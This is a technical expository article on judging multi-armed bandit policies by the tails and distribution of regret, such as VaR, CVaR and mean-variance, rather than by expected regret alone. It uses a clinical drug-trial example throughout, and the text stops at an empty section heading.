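# Judging bandit policies by tail risk and reward distributions instead of expected regret alone

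## Bandit problems, regret and quantiles

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines who can learn a machine's odds only by playing it. Each option is called an *arm*, and choosing it once is a *pull*. In the stochastic bandit, the version considered here, each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull draws a new reward at random from it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next arm based on past pulls and their rewards. The *horizon*, T, is the number of pulls in one run.

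For example, suppose doctors in a clinical trial have two drugs for the same illness and 10,000 patients who arrive one at a time. Drug 1 cures 60% of patients and drug 2 cures 50%, but nobody knows this. Each patient gets one drug, and the doctors see the result (1 for a recovery, 0 otherwise) before treating the next patient. If they always prescribe the drug with the better record so far, a few unlucky early patients can lead them to abandon drug 1 permanently. If they keep alternating, half of all patients get the worse drug. Every bandit policy is a compromise between trying arms to learn about them (exploration) and choosing the arm with the best results so far (exploitation).

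In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári call clinical trials an important future application. The current uses they list are mostly on the web, such as news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement. Clinical trials are still the better example for thinking about risk, because the consequences of a bad run are easy to picture.

Researchers usually judge a policy by how much reward it loses on average. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, compare a policy designed only for that average to an investment portfolio chosen for its expected return without regard to other risks. A policy can have an acceptable average loss and still perform very badly in one trial in twenty. How much this should count against the policy, if at all, depends on the measure used.

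### Regret

The *gap* of an arm, Δᵢ, is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and the mean reward of arm i. In the trial, drug 2 has a gap of 0.1 and drug 1 has a gap of zero. Write Nᵢ(T) for the number of times a policy pulls arm i in a run of length T. The *regret* of that run is then

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T),

the sum over arms of gap times number of pulls. A policy that gives drug 2 to 500 of the 10,000 patients has a regret of 50, meaning that it costs 50 recoveries that drug 1 would have produced on average. This is the definition that Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, use, and its technical name is pseudo-regret.

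Regret varies from run to run because the early results vary and the policy reacts to them. *Expected regret* is the mean of regret over all possible runs. Much of the literature calls this mean "regret", which is confusing when discussing the distribution of regret.

*Realised regret* is the best arm's mean times T, minus the reward the policy actually collected. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that it equals regret minus a noise term, the sum of every reward's deviation from its arm's mean. The noise has mean zero, so the two kinds of regret have the same expectation, but they can differ a good deal in a single run. If every patient gets drug 1, regret is zero, but the number of recoveries still varies around 6,000 with a standard deviation of about 49, so realised regret is negative in about half of all runs.

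The noise is luck that no choice of policy can remove, so it is left out. It also has thin tails when the rewards do. In the trial, a realised regret of several hundred would be six or more standard deviations of pure noise, so a regret that large almost certainly means the policy kept prescribing the wrong drug.

### How three policies choose

Three policies appear often in work on regret. The trial can show how they differ after 1,000 patients, when 540 of the 900 on drug 1 have recovered (60%) and 50 of the 100 on drug 2 have (50%).

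**UCB** (upper confidence bound) scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest score. The standard form comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) analyses a tuning in which the bonus after t choices is essentially √(ln t / (2N)), where N is the number of pulls of that arm. (The proof adds a small ln ln t term.) Drug 2 scores about 0.69 and drug 1 about 0.66, so the next patient gets drug 2. Its record is worse, but its bonus is larger because the doctors know less about it.

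**KL-UCB** works in the same optimistic way but computes the score differently. It takes the highest success rate q that the data have not yet made implausible, namely the largest q for which

N · d(p, q) ≤ ln t, where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Here p is the arm's average reward so far, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to use data to distinguish a coin with success rate p from one with rate q. The scores are now 0.68 and 0.66, and drug 2 is again next. The two methods give similar scores when the average reward is near one half, but differ more when it is near 0 or 1. For a drug with 90 recoveries in 100 patients, UCB's score at this point would be 1.09, an impossible recovery rate, while KL-UCB's would be 0.98.

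**Thompson sampling** is a Bayesian method that starts with a prior over possible problems and updates it after each reward. To choose an arm, it draws one problem at random from the updated distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if that draw were the truth (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022, *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*). With a uniform prior on each cure rate, it has about a 3% chance of prescribing drug 2 to the next patient after those 1,000.

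None of these rules requires T in advance. Simchi-Levi and colleagues call such policies any-time policies and contrast them with fixed-time policies, whose choices may depend, even at the first pull, on how long the run will be.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

A policy can have zero expected regret on one problem and still do badly on others. A rule that gives everyone drug 1 has no regret when drug 1 is better, but loses a fixed amount on every patient when drug 2 is better. To exclude rules like this, theorists require a policy to do tolerably well across a whole class of problems. A policy is *consistent* on a class if, on every problem in the class, its expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, such as √T or T^0.01.

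In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that every consistent policy must keep pulling inferior arms at a certain minimum rate. For one-parameter families of reward distributions (the 0-or-1 rewards of the trial, known as Bernoulli rewards, are one such family), the bound for each inferior arm i is

lim inf E[Nᵢ(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) as T → ∞,

where μᵢ is the mean of arm i, μ⋆ is the mean of the best arm and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the family in question. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives the bound on regret: for large T, expected regret is at least about ln T · Σᵢ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ⋆).

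This shape comes from the number of patients needed to establish that drug 2 is worse. Each patient on drug 2 supplies, on average, d(0.5, 0.6) units of evidence against drug 2 being as good as drug 1. A wrong verdict could add regret proportional to T, so a consistent policy has to keep the probability of one to roughly 1 in T, and evidence of that strength takes about ln T / d patients. In the trial, d(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204 and ln 10,000 is 9.21, which gives about 451 patients on drug 2 and an expected regret of about 45. The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so 45 is a rough guide for 10,000 patients, not a strict minimum.

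Fan and Glynn call a consistent policy *optimized* if it matches the bound in the constant 1/d as well as the logarithm. Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB is optimized for Bernoulli rewards, and Fan and Glynn give Thompson sampling as another example. Plain UCB is consistent for rewards between 0 and 1 but generally does not attain the constant. With the tuning above, its guarantee is ln T / (2Δ²) pulls of an inferior arm, and the factor of 2 cannot be improved. For cure rates of 60% and 50% the difference is small, since UCB's guarantee is 50 ln T and the bound is 49 ln T. For rates of 90% and 80%, which Garivier and Cappé used in their first simulation, the guarantee is still 50 ln T but the bound is 22.5 ln T.

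A policy is "optimized" relative to a class of reward distributions, so it can be optimized for Bernoulli rewards and not for others. The term also concerns only expected regret. Fan and Glynn's main result is that, for many such classes, optimized policies have a heavy regret tail, which means that the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as a power of x.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

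To describe the bad end of a distribution, the bandit literature borrows two measures from finance. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is a quantile, the cut-off that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within that worst share; some authors call it expected shortfall. For a reward X, where low values are bad,

VaR_α(X) = the smallest y such that P(X ≤ y) ≥ α,

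CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du.

The integral averages all the quantiles up to level α. When X has a continuous distribution, this equals the mean of X given that X is at or below its VaR. With discrete outcomes the two can differ, because the outcome at the cut-off may have more probability than is needed to fill the share α, and CVaR then counts only the part needed. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out this general case in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. An example in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) averages the worst five-twelfths of six equally likely losses. The average includes all of the two largest losses and half of the third largest, so the weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

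For regret high values are bad, and the definitions turn round:

VaR_α(R) = the smallest x such that P(R ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α,

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(R) du.

From here on, α means the share of bad outcomes, for both reward and regret. At α = 0.05, VaR is the 5th percentile of reward or the 95th percentile of regret, and CVaR is the average of the worst 5% in either case.

Published papers use different conventions, so a reader who carries a formula from one to another can measure the wrong tail. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, work with rewards, the lower tail and a small α, as here. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, also start from profits and a small α, but they flip the sign of the result, so a larger number means more risk. Sarykalin and colleagues work with losses, the upper tail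 and a confidence level near 1, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in the other two papers. They also quote a formula for expected shortfall that integrates over levels from 0 to α, but it follows the profit convention and would average the mildest losses if applied to their loss scale.

The survey by Tan and colleagues is the source most likely to mislead readers with a background in bandits. It describes arms with rewards but defines CVaR on the upper tail, with α near 1. Its main algorithm *minimises* the risk score, which makes sense if X is a loss. Applied to rewards at α = 0.95, the formula gives the average of the best 5% of outcomes.

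### Three distributions that "risk" can refer to

Even with the signs settled, we still need to specify which distribution the measure applies to. A bandit policy may be called "risk-averse" based on the reward from a single pull, the rewards within one run, or the total reward from each of many runs.

For a single pull, the relevant distribution is that of the arm's outcomes, and risk means what can happen to one patient on one drug. Cassel and colleagues give the standard motivation that the drug with the best average outcome may have a high success rate but a fatality rate that is far from negligible. Scoring each arm by the lower tail of its outcomes exposes this risk. Tan and colleagues formalise the idea by replacing each arm's mean with a risk score and defining regret in terms of that score.

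Cassel and colleagues treat all the rewards that a policy collected in one run, from whichever arms, as a single distribution, such as the 10,000 outcomes of one trial. They apply CVaR or another measure to this empirical distribution. CVaR describes how the worst-off patients in that trial fared. They then take the *expected value* of the result over runs, so a rare trial that goes wrong from start to finish is averaged in with all the good ones.

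The third distribution is of total reward or regret over many imagined repetitions of the entire trial, with one value per repetition. Its bad end consists of whole trials with low total reward or high regret. The regret tail is the probability, under this distribution, that regret exceeds a large threshold x.

The risk of one pull is not always enough to calculate the risk of the total reward. The variance of a sum of n independent draws is n times the variance of one draw, but *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) states that other risk measures, such as VaR, need not follow any such rule. In the trial, the 5th percentile of the outcome for one patient on drug 1 is 0, because 40% of patients do not recover. For 10,000 patients on drug 1, the 5th percentile of total recoveries is about 5,920, whereas multiplying the single-patient figure by 10,000 gives 0.

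When outcomes are 0 or 1, the first two distributions are almost useless for comparing policies at α = 0.05. For a single patient, both drugs have a VaR and a CVaR of zero. Within a run, at least 500 patients are practically certain to fail to recover under any policy, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures. A policy that sometimes prescribes the wrong drug to everyone would score the same on these measures as one that never does.

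### Two policies with the same expected regret

We can compare two imaginary policies in the same trial, with T = 10,000 and a gap of 0.1. Policy A always has a regret of 97.5, because it gives drug 2, the worse drug, to 975 patients in every run. Policy B has a regret of 50 in 95% of runs, with 500 patients on drug 2. In the other 5% its regret is 1,000, because all 10,000 patients get drug 2. Policy B exaggerates a pattern that Garivier and Cappé describe in ordinary bandit policies, where most runs have low regret and a few get stuck on the wrong arm.

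B's expected regret is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 97.5, the same as A's. The other measures disagree about which policy is better:

| Measure of regret | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Median | 97.5 | 50 |
| 95th percentile (VaR, α = 0.05) | 97.5 | 50 |
| 99th percentile (VaR, α = 0.01) | 97.5 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst 10% (CVaR, α = 0.10) | 97.5 | 525 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR, α = 0.05) | 97.5 | 1,000 |

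Someone who reports the 95th percentile will recommend B, but would recommend A at the 99th. Under VaR, the recommendation changes at α = 0.05, which is the probability of a ruined run. Under CVaR, A is better at every α below 1, and the policies tie at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean. The size of A's advantage still depends on α. For α of 0.05 or more, B's CVaR is 50 + 47.5/α, which falls as α rises because the worst share of runs then includes more good ones.

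Exactly 95% of B's runs have a regret of 50, so any number from 50 to 1,000 could count as the 95th percentile. The definition above takes the smallest, 50. Applying the definition for rewards to the same policy's mean recoveries (5,950 in a good run, 5,000 in a bad one) gives a 5th percentile of 5,000, which corresponds to a regret of 1,000. The two definitions therefore give opposite ends of the interval for the same policy and level. Computing CVaR as the average regret of runs at or above the VaR of 50 is also misleading, because that average includes every run. It equals 97.5, which makes B look no worse than A, whereas the general definition of CVaR gives 1,000.

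Running more simulations would not determine the percentile. Acerbi and Tasche point out that when a quantile is not unique, the usual sample estimate never converges, but keeps returning to both ends of the interval of valid quantiles however large the sample. For policy B, the estimate would keep jumping between 50 and 1,000, while the average of the worst 5% of simulated runs would converge to 1,000.

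## The case for expected regret

Policies A and B have the same expected regret, although B gives every patient the wrong drug in one trial out of twenty. Researchers still rely on expected regret, partly because it is mathematically convenient and partly because it is the right target for someone whose losses average out over many runs.

### One term per arm

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so expected regret splits into one term for each arm:

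E[R(T)] = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ(T)].

A theorist can bound expected regret by working out how often the policy pulls each inferior arm, one arm at a time. This works even though the pull counts depend on each other (a patient who gets one drug does not get the other).

*The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) analyzes UCB with a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) by sorting the pulls of an inferior arm into three groups. About 2 ln T / Δ² pulls happen while the arm's bonus is still large enough to cover the gap Δ. Others happen because the arm's average reward is well above its true mean, or because the best arm's score has dropped below its true mean. Both kinds of error eventually stop, since the averages converge and the bonus of an arm that isn't being pulled keeps rising. The calculation involves only the inferior arm and the best arm.

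Quantiles do not add up in this way. Suppose two inferior arms each contribute a regret of 100 in 4% of runs and nothing otherwise, so the 95th percentile of each contribution is 0. If the bad runs never coincide, 8% of runs have a regret of 100, and the 95th percentile of the total is 100. If they always coincide, that percentile is 0. The expected total is 8 in both cases.

Measures of variability cause a different difficulty, because even someone who knew the arms perfectly might have to switch between them. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (Vakili and Zhao, 2016) scores a run by how much its rewards vary around their own average, minus a multiple of their total, so low scores are better. The effect of one pull on the score then depends on all the other rewards in the run. For example, two of the paper's arms have Gaussian rewards, one with mean 0 and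 variance 1 and the other with mean 1 and variance 2.1. In a run of two pulls with the multiple set to 1, the second pull should go to the arm with mean 1 if the first reward was above 0.05, and to the other arm if it was below, because two similar rewards keep the variation down. Under expected regret, someone who knows the arms always pulls the one with the higher mean.

### Knowing when a policy cannot be improved

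The Lai–Robbins bound limits how low expected regret can go, and KL-UCB reaches that limit for 0-or-1 rewards. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, prove that their policy reaches the general form of the bound for a much wider range of problems. In the general bound, the divergence d(μᵢ, μ⋆) becomes the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from arm i's true distribution to any distribution in the class with a mean of at least μ⋆. This measures how hard it is to rule out the most plausible alternative in which arm i is as good as the best arm. Their policy scores arms as KL-UCB does, but searches over every distribution in the class.

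The policy attains the bound, including the constant, for rewards in a known range. It also attains it for some heavy-tailed rewards if the designer knows a bound on a moment of order above 1. Some such restriction is necessary because, if the class of reward distributions is too large, the divergence is zero and no policy can guarantee logarithmic regret.

Other measures have lower bounds too. Vakili and Zhao prove that regret in their mean-variance score must grow at least like ln T on a fixed problem and like T^(2/3) in the worst case, and that known policies achieve these rates. But their upper and lower bounds match only in growth rate. For expected regret, the constant matches as well, so someone with a new policy can tell whether further improvement is possible at long horizons.

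The Lai–Robbins bound is less useful at short horizons. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, simulated UCB on two arms and found that the Lai–Robbins formula matched its expected regret only when the gap was large. Their own formula, which accounts for the horizon, matched at every gap they tried. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match at finite horizons for the policies it analyses.

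The drug trial has the same problem. The long-run formula for UCB, 50 ln T, predicts about 460 patients on drug 2. *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (Chen and Lu, 2025) uses a better approximation, which assumes that UCB keeps the scores of the two arms equal. For the trial this gives about 310 patients, or a regret of 31. The long-run formula leaves out drug 1's bonus, which is still 0.02, a fifth of the gap, after 9,690 patients.

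### Typical runs and rare ones

An average can be unrepresentative. No run of policy B has a regret anywhere near 97.5. For UCB and Thompson sampling the average is more informative, at least at long horizons. Fan and Glynn consider Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and gaps that stay fixed as T grows. They prove that, with probability 1,

R(T) / ln T → Σᵢ 2/Δᵢ,

where the sum is over the inferior arms. Expected regret divided by ln T has the same limit. They also prove a central limit theorem, in which ⇒ means that the distribution converges:

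(R(T) − Σᵢ (2/Δᵢ) ln T) / √(Σᵢ (8/Δᵢ²) ln T) ⇒ N(0, 1).

Regret in a typical run differs from the mean by an amount of order √(ln T). UCB with two arms is the simplest example. After j pulls of the inferior arm, UCB returns to it once the bonus √(2 ln t / j) exceeds the gap Δ, at about t = exp(jΔ²/2). These times grow exponentially in j, so UCB pulls the inferior arm about 2 ln T / Δ² times by time T. Random variation in the inferior arm's rewards makes each return earlier or later, which produces the Gaussian fluctuations in regret. The best arm contributes almost nothing to them because its average barely moves after so many pulls. With several inferior arms, the pull counts become independent in the limit and their variances add.

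Regret can still vary widely around its mean at practical horizons, though. With two arms, the theorem gives a ratio of standard deviation to mean of √(2 / ln T), whatever the gap between the arms. This ratio is 47% at T = 10,000 and 38% at a million, and would reach 10% only at about T = 10^87. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, with horizons up to 50,000, the theorem predicted the mean and standard deviation of UCB's regret well. It was less accurate for Thompson sampling, whose regret was more often either very low or quite high.

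Chen and Lu extend the central limit theorem for UCB to gaps that shrink as the horizon grows. When the gap is of order √(ln T / T), the policy can barely distinguish the arms and gives each a substantial share of the pulls. Regret is then of order √(T ln T), with fluctuations of order √T. These fluctuations are far larger than with a fixed gap, but their ratio to typical regret shrinks at the same slow rate, 1/√(ln T).

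All these theorems describe the bulk of the distribution. Fan and Glynn's work on fragility shows that the mean of *squared* regret grows at least roughly as fast as T for optimized policies, whereas the variance in the central limit theorem grows only like ln T. The difference comes from very bad runs that are too rare to affect the limiting distribution.

Ignoring rare runs with very high regret would be worse than using a mean that includes them. Chen and Lu study versions of UCB with a bonus of f(t)/√N, where a slower-growing f means less exploration. Less exploration reduces both typical regret and its typical fluctuation at every gap size, so someone who looked only at typical runs would explore as little as possible. If f grows more slowly than √(ln t), typical regret at a fixed gap grows more slowly than ln T, but the Lai–Robbins bound implies that expected regret cannot grow this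 slowly on every problem. Rare runs with very high regret account for the difference. A researcher who minimises the median might choose such a policy, while one who minimises expected regret would reject it because those runs raise the mean.

A low expected regret also limits how often a run can go badly wrong. Runs with a regret of at least x contribute at least x · P(R(T) ≥ x) to the mean, and regret is never negative, so

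P(R(T) ≥ x) ≤ E[R(T)] / x.

This is Markov's inequality. If expected regret is at most C ln T, setting x = cT gives

P(R(T) ≥ cT) ≤ (C/c) · (ln T) / T.

A policy with logarithmic expected regret therefore has linear regret with probability at most of order (ln T)/T. If expected regret in the trial equals the Lai–Robbins figure of 45, the chance that at least half of the patients get drug 2, for a regret of 500 or more, is at most 9%. With a million patients, the Lai–Robbins figure rises to about 68, and the bound on that chance falls to 0.14%.

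When expected regret is of order ln T, Markov's inequality gives real but limited protection by keeping the probability of linear regret to at most order (ln T)/T. A loss of order T with that probability contributes order ln T to expected regret, so the inequality alone would allow all of a policy's expected regret to come from runs with linear regret. Fan and Glynn prove that for many reward classes, an optimized policy's probability of linear regret is not much below this limit.

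### Many trials or one

If a hospital network runs 1,000 independent trials like this one using policy B, its total regret has a mean of 97,500 and a standard deviation of about 6,500, under 7% of the mean. With a policy C that has a regret of exactly 110 in every trial, the total is 110,000. B has the lower total about 97% of the time, so a network that cares about total recoveries should choose B, even though some of its trials are ruined.

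This argument requires independent trials and bounded losses. Regret in one trial cannot exceed 1,000, so no single trial can dominate the total. If one faulty laboratory test could ruin hundreds of trials at once, the total would be much less predictable. A website that runs thousands of separate experiments on headlines or adverts nearly meets both conditions.

With only one trial, the choice is between a certain regret of 110 and a 5% chance of 1,000, with no other trials to average out a bad result. Expected regret may still be the right measure. If each additional failure to recover is equally bad, expected-utility theory recommends minimising the expected number of failures, even for a decision made once. This argument doesn't hold when each additional loss does more harm than the last. Vakili and Zhao give the example of retirement savings, where an investor may care more about variation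 in the final return than about fluctuations along the way. Someone who risks poverty in old age has good reason to give up some expected return for a safer outcome.

It also matters who bears the losses. Nineteen good trials do not help the patients in the twentieth, and Panda and Agrawal mention clinical trials as a setting where one high-regret run can expose many patients to an inferior treatment. But A and B both give drug 2 to 975 patients on average, so a patient who does not know how the trial will go, or when they will join it, has a 9.75% chance of getting drug 2 under either policy. An objection to B therefore has to be about how it concentrates harm on everyone in the same trial. Ranking policies by expected regret assumes that this concentration does not matter in itself, which is an ethical judgement that some people will reject.

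### When one loss can outweigh everything

The averaging argument fails more completely when a single decision can cause unlimited loss. Most bandit theory assumes bounded rewards, or at least bounded expected rewards, so a policy can try anything once and make up the loss later. Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*, pointing out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving more safely afterwards.

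In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees an input x in each round, a point in n-dimensional space, and then either commits or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing means following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent observes this reward with noise. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. They assume that committing is beneficial at the origin and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than it would by making the better choice in every round.

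They first prove that some caution is necessary. If the inputs have infinite average distance from the origin, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite *expected* regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by pulling every arm. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if every input lies at distance T, where committing might give a reward of 1 or of 1 − LT. A single attempt could add LT − 1 to the regret, and never committing could add T.

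Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). It then follows a simple rule:

- If the input is outside the cubes that cover the ball, abstain.
- If it is inside, commit unless the average reward so far in that cube, plus a margin for noise and a margin of L√n·w for variation within the cube, is below zero.

Within the ball, the algorithm is as optimistic as UCB, because it keeps committing until the data show that a cube is harmful. Its caution comes only from the ball's boundary. Rewards fall by at most L per unit of distance, so the expected loss from any one commitment is at most about L ln T. The ball grows with the horizon, so the algorithm takes bigger risks when it has more time to recover from them.

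For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ describes the size of the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, but sometimes only slightly. With ten-dimensional inputs the first term contains T^(11/12). If the probability of an input beyond distance r falls like 1/r, the agent abstains on roughly 7% of inputs at a horizon of one million, including any on which committing would have been safe.

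The guarantee is still about expected regret, so unbounded losses are a problem for standard exploration but do not by themselves require a different measure. An agent that minimises expected regret in this model has to be cautious because a single disaster can dominate the mean. The result assumes that the agent can abstain safely and knows L, the noise level and the horizon. It also covers only losses that are irreparable relative to a given horizon. A loss of size T ruins a run of length T, but a much longer run can absorb it. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling permanent damage with states that the agent can never leave, which a bandit problem does not have.

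## Scoring each arm by a quantile or another risk measure

Under expected regret, the best arm is the one with the highest mean reward. Suppose doctors are comparing a strong drug with a mild one and measure each outcome in years of healthy life gained or lost. The strong drug adds 5 years for 97% of patients and kills the other 3%, who lose 40 years each. The mild drug adds 3 years for everyone. The strong drug has the higher mean, 3.65 years against 3, so a policy with low expected regret will learn to give it to nearly everyone, killing about 300 patients in a trial of 10,000.

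One response is to keep the bandit problem as it is but score each arm by something other than its mean. Four scores appear often in this literature:

- **Mean-variance.** Sani, Lazaric and Munos, in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, score an arm with mean μ and variance σ² by σ² − ρμ, where low scores are better. A larger ρ means more tolerance of risk.
- **Entropic risk.** Maillard (2013) used the score −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)], which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight as θ rises.
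- **CVaR.** Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2013) built a policy called MaRaB on CVaR estimates. Cassel and colleagues point out that its analysis still concerns average reward, and assumes that the arm with the best CVaR also has the best mean.
- **VaR.** Yu and Nikolova, in *Sample Complexity of Risk-Averse Bandit-Arm Selection*, rank arms by a quantile of a single reward, as well as by CVaR and mean-variance.

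The scores disagree about the two drugs:

| Score | Strong drug | Mild drug | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.65 | 3 | Strong |
| 5th percentile (VaR, α = 0.05) | 5 | 3 | Strong |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR, α = 0.05) | −22 | 3 | Mild |
| Mean-variance, ρ = 10 (low is better) | 22.4 | −30 | Mild |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 3.31 | 3 | Strong |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | −8.0 | 3 | Mild |

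VaR misses the deaths because they make up only 3% of outcomes, less than the 5% that it cuts off. Mean-variance ranks the mild drug above the strong one at ρ = 10, but below it once ρ exceeds about 91. It also penalises variation that comes from unusually good outcomes. Suppose a third drug adds 3 years for half of patients and 10 years for the other half. At ρ = 3 it scores −7.25 and the mild drug scores −9, so mean-variance ranks the mild drug higher even though no patient would do better on it.

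The choice of score matters only if the arms' distributions differ in shape. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja show in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* that in the standard one-parameter families, VaR and CVaR rise with the parameter, as the mean does. In the original trial, where outcomes were 0 or 1, no choice of quantile or CVaR level would rank drug 2 above drug 1.

Someone who dislikes the strong drug could also keep judging by the mean but change the rewards. If a death counted as a loss of more than about 62 years instead of 40, the mild drug would have the higher mean. Using entropic risk is equivalent to changing the rewards, since it ranks arms exactly as the mean of the transformed reward −exp(−θX) does, and an ordinary bandit policy could run on the transformed rewards. No fixed transformation of the rewards reproduces CVaR, because the weight it gives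 an outcome depends on how that outcome ranks among the arm's other outcomes.

### Estimating a quantile from sorted rewards

Sorting an arm's N rewards from lowest to highest and taking the one at rank 0.05N, rounded up, gives an estimate of the arm's 5th percentile. With 1,000 patients this is the 50th lowest outcome, and the average of the lowest 50 estimates CVaR.

Even with many patients, the quantile estimate can be poor. Tran-Thanh and Yu (2014), in *Functional Bandits*, use a standard result from order statistics, that its variance is about

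α(1 − α) / (N f²),

where f is the density of rewards at the true quantile. If few outcomes fall near the quantile, neighbouring rewards in the sorted list are far apart, and a change of one rank moves the estimate a long way. (Yu and Nikolova's sample-size theorem for VaR assumes an upper bound on the density, but the argument needs a lower bound, for this reason.)

A policy like UCB also needs an optimistic estimate. Torossian, Garivier and Picheny (2019), in *X-Armed Bandits*, derive one by counting. Let q be the true α-quantile of a continuous distribution. Each of the arm's N rewards falls at or below q with probability α, so the number that do is binomial, whatever the distribution's shape. With high probability, the share of rewards at or below q is therefore less than α + ε, where ε is about √(ln t / (2N)). When this holds, q lies below the reward at rank N(α + ε), so that reward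 can serve as the upper confidence bound.

For 1,000 patients and t = 10,000, ε is 0.068. The estimate of the 5th percentile is the 50th lowest outcome, and the upper bound is the 118th lowest. There is no lower bound, because α − ε is negative. A Kullback–Leibler version, built like KL-UCB, takes account of the fact that a proportion near 5% varies less than one near 50%. It gives an interval from about the 24th to the 83rd lowest outcome. In one of Torossian and colleagues' tests, on a 90th percentile, the simpler bound needed 15,000 samples to reach an accuracy that the Kullback–Leibler version reached with 5,000. (Their problem has a continuum of arms, and they judge only the final recommendation.)

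Scoring arms by a quantile (VaR) also works for unbounded rewards, whereas scoring them by CVaR requires further assumptions. Suppose an arm has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of one million. This lowers its CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20, but there is only a 1% chance of seeing the loss in 10,000 pulls. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the reward distributions are unrestricted, no method can reliably identify the arm with the best CVaR from a finite expected number of samples. They give methods for identifying the arm with the best VaR for arbitrary distributions, and the arm with the best CVaR given a known bound on a moment of order above 1.

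*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) gives algorithms that don't require knowing the moment bound. They clip every reward to a range that widens as samples accumulate, so a single extreme value cannot dominate the estimate early on. Such a moment must still be finite, and the probability of choosing the wrong arm falls more slowly than it would if the bound were known.

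Most of this work on quantiles concerns *best-arm identification*, in which the learner experiments first and only the final choice counts. Yu and Nikolova's example is a transmitter that can test several radio channels before sending one important message. Tran-Thanh and Yu's method, which suits this kind of problem, samples all remaining arms equally, drops those with the worst estimates and repeats until one is left. In a clinical trial, however, the experiments are themselves treatments, so their outcomes for patients count too.

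### Regret in terms of a risk measure

The simplest way to count that cost is to replace each arm's mean by its risk score. Let cᵢ be the CVaR of arm i and c⋆ the highest CVaR of any arm. The CVaR regret of a run is

R_α(T) = Σᵢ (c⋆ − cᵢ) Nᵢ(T).

*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* uses the expected value of this quantity. Like expected regret, this has one term per arm.

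In the example, the mild drug is now the best arm, and each patient given the strong drug adds 25 to the CVaR regret. A policy that gives all 10,000 patients the mild drug has zero CVaR regret, but its ordinary regret is 6,500 years of healthy life. That figure already accounts for the 300 deaths the policy avoids, at 40 years each. Doctors who prefer the mild drug at these values have to believe that a large loss to a few people is worse than an equal total loss spread over many.

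The alternative is to apply the risk measure to the rewards that a policy actually collects. For mean-variance, Sani, Lazaric and Munos compare the score of a run's rewards with the score that the best arm would have produced in the same number of pulls. Switching between arms then has a cost of its own, which they call *exploration risk*. Their policy, MV-LCB, works like UCB with the direction reversed. It pulls the arm with the lowest value of

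estimated mean-variance − (5 + ρ) √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where δ sets the level of confidence.

The exploration risk can be large. Suppose that each of two arms always gives the same reward, that the two rewards differ, and that ρ = 0, so only variance counts. Both arms have zero variance and are equally good, so MV-LCB keeps alternating between them. However long the run lasts, the variance of its rewards is a quarter of the squared difference between the two amounts, whereas it would be zero if the policy stuck to either arm.

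### Scoring the rewards of a whole run

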